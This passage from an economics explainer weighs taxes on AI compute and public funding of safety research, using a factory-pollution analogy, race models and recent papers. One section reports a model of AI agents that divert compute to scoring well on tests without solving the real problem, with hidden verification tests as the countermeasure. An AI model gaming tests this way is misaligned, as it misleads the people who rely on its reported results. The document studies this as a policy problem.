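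Faivre and Cen also see a practical advantage to taxes in the United States, where Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, while many other kinds of regulation need a larger one. This may be a better argument for using the tax system than any economic one, though it could tempt lawmakers to tax harms that call for a different remedy. Faivre and Cen doubt, for example, that taxes suit invasions of privacy or discrimination.

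The American bills and plans they describe mostly aim at other harms. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund. Because companies would pay it once, whatever they did next, it would not change their development or safety research unless they expected another such tax. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would use contributions from technology firms to help workers, build infrastructure and repair environmental damage. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use. Any of these might be a good policy for its own purpose, but a company that uses very little electricity per calculation can still build a dangerous model.

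The AI Futures Project would regulate compute directly. As Gan describes the proposal, developers would have to reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. They would also face limits on the models they use for research and a monthly ceiling on risk. Because the customer share could not fall below its minimum, extra safety compute would eventually have to come from capability research.

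Requiring developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety works like a tax on their other compute, with the revenue earmarked for safety. If the minimum is 20 per cent, a developer that wants four more chips for other work has to buy one more for safety, which adds 25 per cent to the cost of the four. In general, a minimum share of f adds f/(1 − f) to the cost, so a minimum of one third would add 50 per cent. The rule both discourages development and funds mitigation, and because it applies to every developer, no developer can leave safety research to the others.

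But a single floor then sets both the charge and the budget. In the factory example, the right charge and the right budget can move in opposite directions, so one floor will suit both only by luck. The floor also counts chips rather than results, so a developer could meet it with research that teaches nobody anything. Officials may also struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

Earlier targets vary widely. In 2023, OpenAI promised to use, over four years, 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. In 2024, researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan reports that safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026.

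### Existing taxes and public money

Virginia has come closest to a tax of this kind in the United States. Its lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. The tax responds to the local costs of data centres, and nothing in their account suggests that the money goes to safety research. If it is the first such tax, probably no American tax on AI already funds safety work. It is less certain whether another country has a tax that does.

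Public spending on AI safety is small compared with the sums in Jones's model, and in the United States it has been falling. Chevalier (2025) writes in *Existential AI risk* that Congress and the President cut spending on AI risk in the 2026 budgets but maintained spending on asteroid defence. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Asteroid defence gives some idea of what governments will pay to prevent a disaster that might kill everyone. The United States spent less than $2 billion on it between 2015 and 2024, and about $300 million in 2025. By Chevalier's rough estimate, a generous total of $3 billion reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That is equivalent to saving about 4,000 lives at $750,000 each, a tenth of what each life would be worth in Jones's model. Lack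 of public support doesn't explain the low spending, since only 9 per cent of adults in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should stay out of asteroid defence.

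## How developers and countries respond to the tax and the funding

The factory owner only had to weigh his own profits against the tax, but AI developers also respond to each other. A developer that slows down may lose the market to one that doesn't, and a country that taxes development may drive it abroad. Under some assumptions, taxing compute or subsidizing a careful developer can even increase the danger.

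### A race that neither side wants

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to race towards a very powerful AI system or to pause. The winner earns $100 billion if there is no disaster. A disaster costs each of them $150 billion, even if only one of them raced. The chance of a disaster is 45 per cent if one races and 50 per cent if both do. With these invented figures, a developer can expect the following profit, in billions of dollars:

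| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −67.5 |
| Race | −12.5 | −50 |

Both would be better off if they both paused. But if one expects the other to race, it loses less by racing too, because pausing alone hardly reduces the danger and gives up any chance of the prize.

A $20 billion tax on racing would lead both developers to pause. Racing against a rival would then cost a developer $70 billion on average, more than the $67.5 billion it would lose by pausing, so each would pause whatever it expected the other to do. Because neither would race, the tax would achieve its purpose without raising any revenue.

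*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a similar race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety. When the same resources are spread across more firms, a larger share of those resources goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

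This may explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while still investing in it. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, points out that firms may want rules that bind everyone, because these reduce the pressure to neglect safety. A firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly may also lead its competitors to slow down.

More safety research doesn't necessarily end a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes the safe level. If the firms are equally advanced and not too far past that level, they can both pause. But if each expects the other to race, both may still race, even when safety improves almost as fast as AI can.

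Competition can help with less serious risks. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers businesses that build products on the same AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The company that supplies the model may still spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, so its result doesn't contradict the racing models.

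### When dearer compute makes AI safer

A tax on compute raises the cost of making AI safe as well as the cost of making it powerful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines which effect is stronger.

In their model, each developer uses some compute for performance, Xₚ, and some for safety, Xₛ. Leaving out constants, the performance of its AI is

p = Xₚ^β

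and the odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

s = Xₛ^α / p^θ

Odds of 4, for example, mean an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. α and β measure how much extra compute improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder a powerful system is to make safe. Putting the two equations together gives

s = Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ)

If a tax leads a developer to cut both kinds of compute by the same proportion, the loss of safety compute lowers s and the loss of performance compute raises it. The second effect is stronger if θβ is greater than α. Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, dearer compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if

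θ > α/β

They checked this with many sets of numbers on a computer but did not prove it for every case.

A rebate on safety compute would help. The table compares a tax that halves both safety and performance compute with a tax and rebate that together halve only performance compute, assuming α and β are both 0.5.

| θ | Change in the odds of safety, tax on all compute | Change in the odds of safety, tax with a rebate |
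|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16% | +19% |
| 1 | 0 | +41% |
| 2 | +41% | +100% |

With the rebate, the tax improves safety whenever more powerful systems are harder to make safe. It would still reduce safety if θ were negative, which could happen where customers buy only safe products. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a possible example.

To pay the rebate, officials have to know which chips are used for safety research. A developer that spends $10 billion on compute and pays a 10 per cent tax could save $100 million by relabelling $1 billion of ordinary research as safety work. As with the deposit on bottles, false claims can at worst cancel the tax, as long as the rebate never exceeds the tax paid. Officials could give the rebate only for published research, which would make claims easier to check and let other developers use the results.

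Helping a careful developer can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues find that a moderate subsidy to one developer often makes a disaster more likely, because the developer spends some of the money on performance and its competitors neglect safety to keep up. A very large subsidy makes a disaster less likely, because it puts the developer so far ahead that the others can hardly compete, and the developer can then concentrate on safety. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that earned more from a more powerful system would have less reason to stop improving performance.

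Which developer to subsidise also depends on what makes a developer careful. If one developer believes safety is very hard to achieve and its rival thinks it is trivial, subsidising the first is the better choice, at least when only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. But if they differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, helping the more worried one may lead the other to take more risks, while the worried one would have been fairly careful without help. A government that funds only "responsible" developers could therefore make the race more dangerous.

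In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. When there are few firms, more resources may make the outcome safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. A compute tax on an industry with few firms could therefore do harm unless it exempts safety research. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris, favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The model also gives some support to a public AI project that puts safety before speed, because such a project could encourage private developers to be more cautious.

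### Safety research that also makes AI more powerful

Some safety research also makes AI more useful. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it less likely to give harmful advice and more likely to do what customers ask. Public money for such research may therefore speed up development.

The factory model can include this effect. Suppose a filter also helps the coal burn better, so that each hour earns the owner an extra £12 × m. His benefit becomes

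B = 100x − x²/2 + 12xm

and the conditions for the best outcome become

100 + 12m − x = 60(1 − m)

9,600m = 72x

The factory should now run for about 87 hours a week instead of 64, with a filter that catches about 65 per cent of the soot instead of 40. The tax falls from £36 an hour to about £21 because the factory emits less soot each hour. Total harm also falls, from £2,304 a week to about £1,815, despite the longer hours.

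The owner also has some reason to buy the filter himself, because he gets £12 of every £72 it is worth, and the neighbours get the other £60. Under the rule s = 1 − ρ, the subsidy should cover five-sixths of the cost. For AI, this means the subsidy should cover a smaller share of the cost of safety research when developers can turn it into better products than when it brings them no sales.

If the tax equals the harm, the government need not worry about the extra activity that mitigation encourages. The last hour the factory runs is worth as much as the harm it does, so running slightly longer causes no net loss. Without a tax, the extra activity can make mitigation harmful overall. Suppose each hour of unfiltered smoke did £300 of damage, and a filter that caught a tenth of the soot added £20 to what each hour earned. An untaxed owner who fitted it would run the factory for 120 hours a week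 instead of 100, and the weekly damage would rise from £30,000 to £32,400. His profit would rise by only £2,200, so the filter would make things worse even if it were free. With a tax equal to the harm, the factory would close whether or not it had the filter.

Mitigation of this kind can also raise the right tax. Let Bₓₘ be how much a unit of mitigation adds to the value of another unit of activity. The earlier rule for how the tax changes with mitigation becomes

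change in t per unit of m = (B''Hₓₘ − HₓₓBₓₘ)/(B'' − Hₓₓ)

When every hour does the same harm, Hₓₓ is zero and the new term disappears. But each further advance in AI may be more dangerous than the last. The tax could then need to be higher if research encourages enough extra development, even though the research makes any given amount of development safer.

This objection therefore strengthens the case for using both the tax and the funding. It is much more serious for a government that funds safety research without taxing development.

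### When nobody knows how well safety research works

In the factory example, the public body knew how much soot each filter would catch. Suppose instead that a £768 filter will catch either 20 or 60 per cent, with equal probability. If the government fixes the tax at £36 in advance, welfare averages 1,280. If it tests the filter first, then charges £48 if the filter catches 20 per cent and £24 if it catches 60 per cent, welfare averages 1,352. So it is better to set the tax after the research results are known, if the government can wait.

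With AI, a regulator may have to commit itself earlier. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that wants to promise both a ceiling on risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per month, and a limit on delay, so that a rival country doesn't take the lead. Gan uses estimates by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped improving its best AI.

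Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much safety research achieves. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research. Developers would have to halve the danger nearly six times to meet the ceiling. If they used all their compute for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's central estimate, and all of them together would take at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may take 12 months longer, so developers have up to 30 months. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan estimates. In practice, it would need to be somewhat more productive, because developers also need compute for development.

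Gan suggests that a developer first put all its compute into safety research for some months, then follow its original development schedule. In the scenario, compute quadruples each year, so a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute for development that would have taken half. It can use the rest for safety research. The research productivity needed to keep both promises this way is at most 21 per cent above the minimum that any plan would need.

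At the lowest research productivity for which it works, the plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years, and all of the value from the first two. If research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, the cheapest such plan needs only 7.5 months of safety work first, and customers lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value. Evidence about how well safety research works is therefore valuable, and may be worth part of the safety budget.

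If safety research is less productive than estimated, a fixed division of compute keeps development on schedule but increases the danger, while a ceiling on risk causes more delay. A fixed tax guarantees neither the schedule nor the level of risk, so a government that uses one would need to review the rate as results come in. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, and Gan's figures mainly show how much depends on it.

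### When developers and the government disagree

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that even if developers can pay for all the damage they do, a tax deters optimistic developers too little because they underestimate what they will have to pay.

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $10 billion. The government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model will do $200 billion of damage, an expected loss of $20 billion. The developer puts the chance at 2 per cent, an expected loss of $4 billion. If the government charges for damage only after it happens, the developer expects to make $6 billion and releases the model. By the government's estimate, the expected net loss to society is $10 billion.

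The government could instead charge the developer $20 billion before release. The developer would then withhold the model, whatever it believed. But both sides could learn more by first trying the model on a limited number of people, and the upfront tax doesn't lead to a trial of the right size.

Say the trial lasts as long as the period after it, and the damage is proportional to the number of users. The chance that the trial shows whether the model is safe rises with the square root of the share of people who take part, and only a full release is certain to show it. If a share f takes part, society expects to lose $10f billion during the trial. A trial that proves the model safe allows a release worth $10 billion. The government thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the model is safe, so it wants to maximise

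9√f − 10f

The best f is about 20 per cent. If the developer pays the upfront tax, it also loses $10f billion during the trial. But it thinks there is a 98 per cent chance that the model is safe, so it maximises 9.8√f − 10f and sets f at about 24 per cent. It exposes too many people because it is too confident that the trial will lead to a profitable release.

Raising the tax on the trial slightly, to a rate of $20.9 billion for a full release, would bring this developer back to 20 per cent. At that rate, a developer that shared the government's view would test on only 17 per cent, which is too few. The government therefore needs a different rate for each belief, but it can't observe beliefs. If it asks developers what they believe, they can lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic. A single rate has to be a compromise between optimists and pessimists.

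Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The government first decides whether a model needs a trial and, if so, how many people may take part. After the trial, it either approves the model or makes the developer withdraw it. In the example, the government would limit the trial to 20 per cent of people. Every developer would include as many people as the limit allows, because the trial earns money and may lead to approval. The government needs only its own estimate of the danger.

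The rule also works when a developer has too little money to pay for a disaster, because it doesn't rely on charging the developer afterwards. Some regulators already do something similar for financial products and self-driving cars. Guerreiro and colleagues also compare the rule with Anthropic's limited release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

The finding applies to a tax charged at one rate per user. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax could have the same effect as their rule if it took all of a developer's revenue whenever its trial was the wrong size, though such a tax would effectively be a regulation. They also note that an upfront tax reaches the first-best outcome in a 2025 model by Gans, which leaves out the hidden beliefs in their own model.

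*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more hopeful about making developers liable. It argues that the same fault could cause either a catastrophe or a smaller disaster that the developer would have to pay for, so a developer that can't tell which would happen has a reason to avoid both. Liability could therefore help prevent catastrophes too large for a developer to pay for, but it would have less effect on a developer that is sure its model is safe.

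The two-stage rule also has limits. If the release can't be reversed, the government can only allow it or forbid it at the start. A trial may come too late if the danger arises during training. The rule also doesn't fund safety research that every developer could use, so it replaces the tax on releasing a model but not the research fund.

### Whether the tax should be positive at all

The case for a tax assumes that slower development is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this can be wrong if some existing technology is dangerous, because people live with that danger for longer when development stalls.

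Suppose existing weapons have a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying civilisation, and new technology will remove the threat in 20 years. The chance of destruction over that time is about 18 per cent. If a tax halves the speed of development, the threat lasts 40 years and the chance rises to about 33 per cent. Suppose the new technology also brings a new danger when it arrives. Even if slower development removed that danger completely, the delay would be worthwhile only if the danger would otherwise exceed about 18 per cent.

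Growth may also reduce risk because richer people are willing to give up more for safety. Risk may rise at first and then fall as governments spend more on protection, and faster growth brings that safer period closer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and could well be high.

In an earlier version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that their argument for faster development concerns acceleration that affects all technologies equally. A tax on frontier AI slows one technology and has little effect on vaccines and clean energy, except where they depend on the most advanced AI. If the tax also comes with money for safety research, it may delay the danger and bring protection sooner. The argument also depends on dangers that build up over time. Faster development doesn't reduce the risk if most of it comes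 from the step to a new technology.

In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter relays a reply by Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk. Dai argues that slower growth leaves more time to make AGI safe, because safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and currently gets less effort. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI mainly creates a new danger or mainly reduces existing ones. A government that expects AI to prevent many other disasters should set a lower tax.

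A tax on compute would also reduce benefits that developers can't charge for, such as ideas that other firms learn from them. In the factory example, suppose each hour also brings other people £20 of such benefits. The right tax is then 60(1 − m) − 20. The factory should run for 96 hours with a filter that catches 60 per cent of the soot, and the tax falls from £36 to £4 an hour. If the benefits were slightly larger, the tax would become a subsidy.

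But the right amount to spend on the filter rises from £768 to £1,728 a week, because a filter is more useful when the factory runs longer. So this is a strong objection to a high tax, but not to funding safety. If the benefits come mainly from using AI and the danger from training the most powerful models, the government can also tax training without taxing ordinary use.

### Charging the wrong sector

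A tax on compute can go wrong even within one country. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) divert some compute from their work to something else, such as scoring well on tests without solving the real problem. The more compute the agents divert, the greater the chance of an economy-wide loss.

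In his numerical example, one sector makes software and the other makes devices. The software agents divert 61 per cent of their compute and the device agents only 0.25 per cent. Customers want both products together. If device makers install more compute, they produce more devices, software becomes scarce, and its price rises. Useful work then pays better in software, so the agents there divert less.

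A charge on device makers reverses this. The figures show the effect of a small charge, per unit of the charge.

| Sector charged | Change in total diversion | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Software | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.256 | +0.022 |

Charging devices raises the risk because it discourages growth in that sector, which helps limit the risk from software. Charging both sectors the same amount reduces risk, but by less than charging software alone. Pinter also varied how strongly agents are tempted to divert compute, and a small common charge raised welfare in all 27 combinations he tried. A government that doesn't know which sector creates the risk would probably do better to charge both equally than to guess which one to charge.

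The gains are small. A charge on both sectors equal to 10 per cent of the average cost of installing another unit of compute is worth the same as a 0.047 per cent increase in consumption. Pinter chose the figures as illustrations, and he warns that setting separate rates for each sector would require precise estimates that nobody has made yet.

His model also supports paying for mitigation. Firms can spend money on verification, such as hidden tests that an agent can't prepare for. If all firms spend more on it and keep the same amount of compute, wages rise and weaken the agents' reason to do useful work, so welfare may not improve. If they instead move a little money from compute to verification, welfare rises.

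### Development that moves abroad

Suppose the street lies near a border. For every 10 hours the tax cuts from the home factory's running time, a factory on the other side runs 3 hours more to serve the same customers. That factory has no filter, and its smoke drifts over the same washing. The home factory's filter catches 40 per cent of the soot, so each hour it stops running saves the families £36, but the extra smoke from abroad costs them 0.3 × £60 = £18. With that filter, the right tax is therefore £18 an hour. If 6 of every 10 hours moved abroad, the tax would do no good, and if more moved, it would do harm.

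A tax in one country can push the taxed activity into others, which economists call leakage. Leakage is worse when the activity moves to places that take less care, and AI may well be such a case, because a system that escapes human control could hurt people in any country. A tax that applies only at home could also make developers less careful by causing them to fall behind foreign competitors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links falling behind to unsafe development.

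Safety research, however, does more good when it spreads. If the foreign factory used the same filter, its extra hours would do only £10.80 of damage to the street for each hour given up at home, and the right tax would be £25.20. A country that publishes its safety research therefore reduces the damage from leakage and can tax its own developers more heavily. It may hesitate to publish if the research also helps a rival build more powerful AI.

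Governments may choose low taxes to attract development or stay ahead. Jensen and colleagues point out that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would probably take time and money away from safety research, and would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research.

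People who favour racing reply that a country can't risk letting a rival gain a decisive military advantage. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and that the winner might not gain such an advantage. Fear of a rival's advantage is also a reason to seek an agreement that stops either side from gaining one. This seems right if each side can check what the other is doing. Without such checks, a country that paused would, like the developers in the first example, have to trust its rival.

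Like the ten factories, countries also have a reason to let others pay for safety research and then use the results. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so if it counts only its own citizens, it ignores most of the lives its research might save. A country with fewer people would ignore an even larger share.

A large country's own share of the benefit, though, may be reason enough for it to spend a great deal. At Jones's figure of about $10 million a life, research that reduced the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $340 billion to the United States alone, so the country could gain even if it paid for all of the research itself.

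Spending on asteroid defence suggests that governments don't spend on that scale even to protect their own people. Chevalier's figure of $750,000 a life covers only American lives, so free riding alone can't easily explain why it is so far below Jones's. If the asteroid would have killed everyone on earth, the same money protected about 24 times as many people, at only about $30,000 a life. These are averages, and the next dollar might have protected fewer people.
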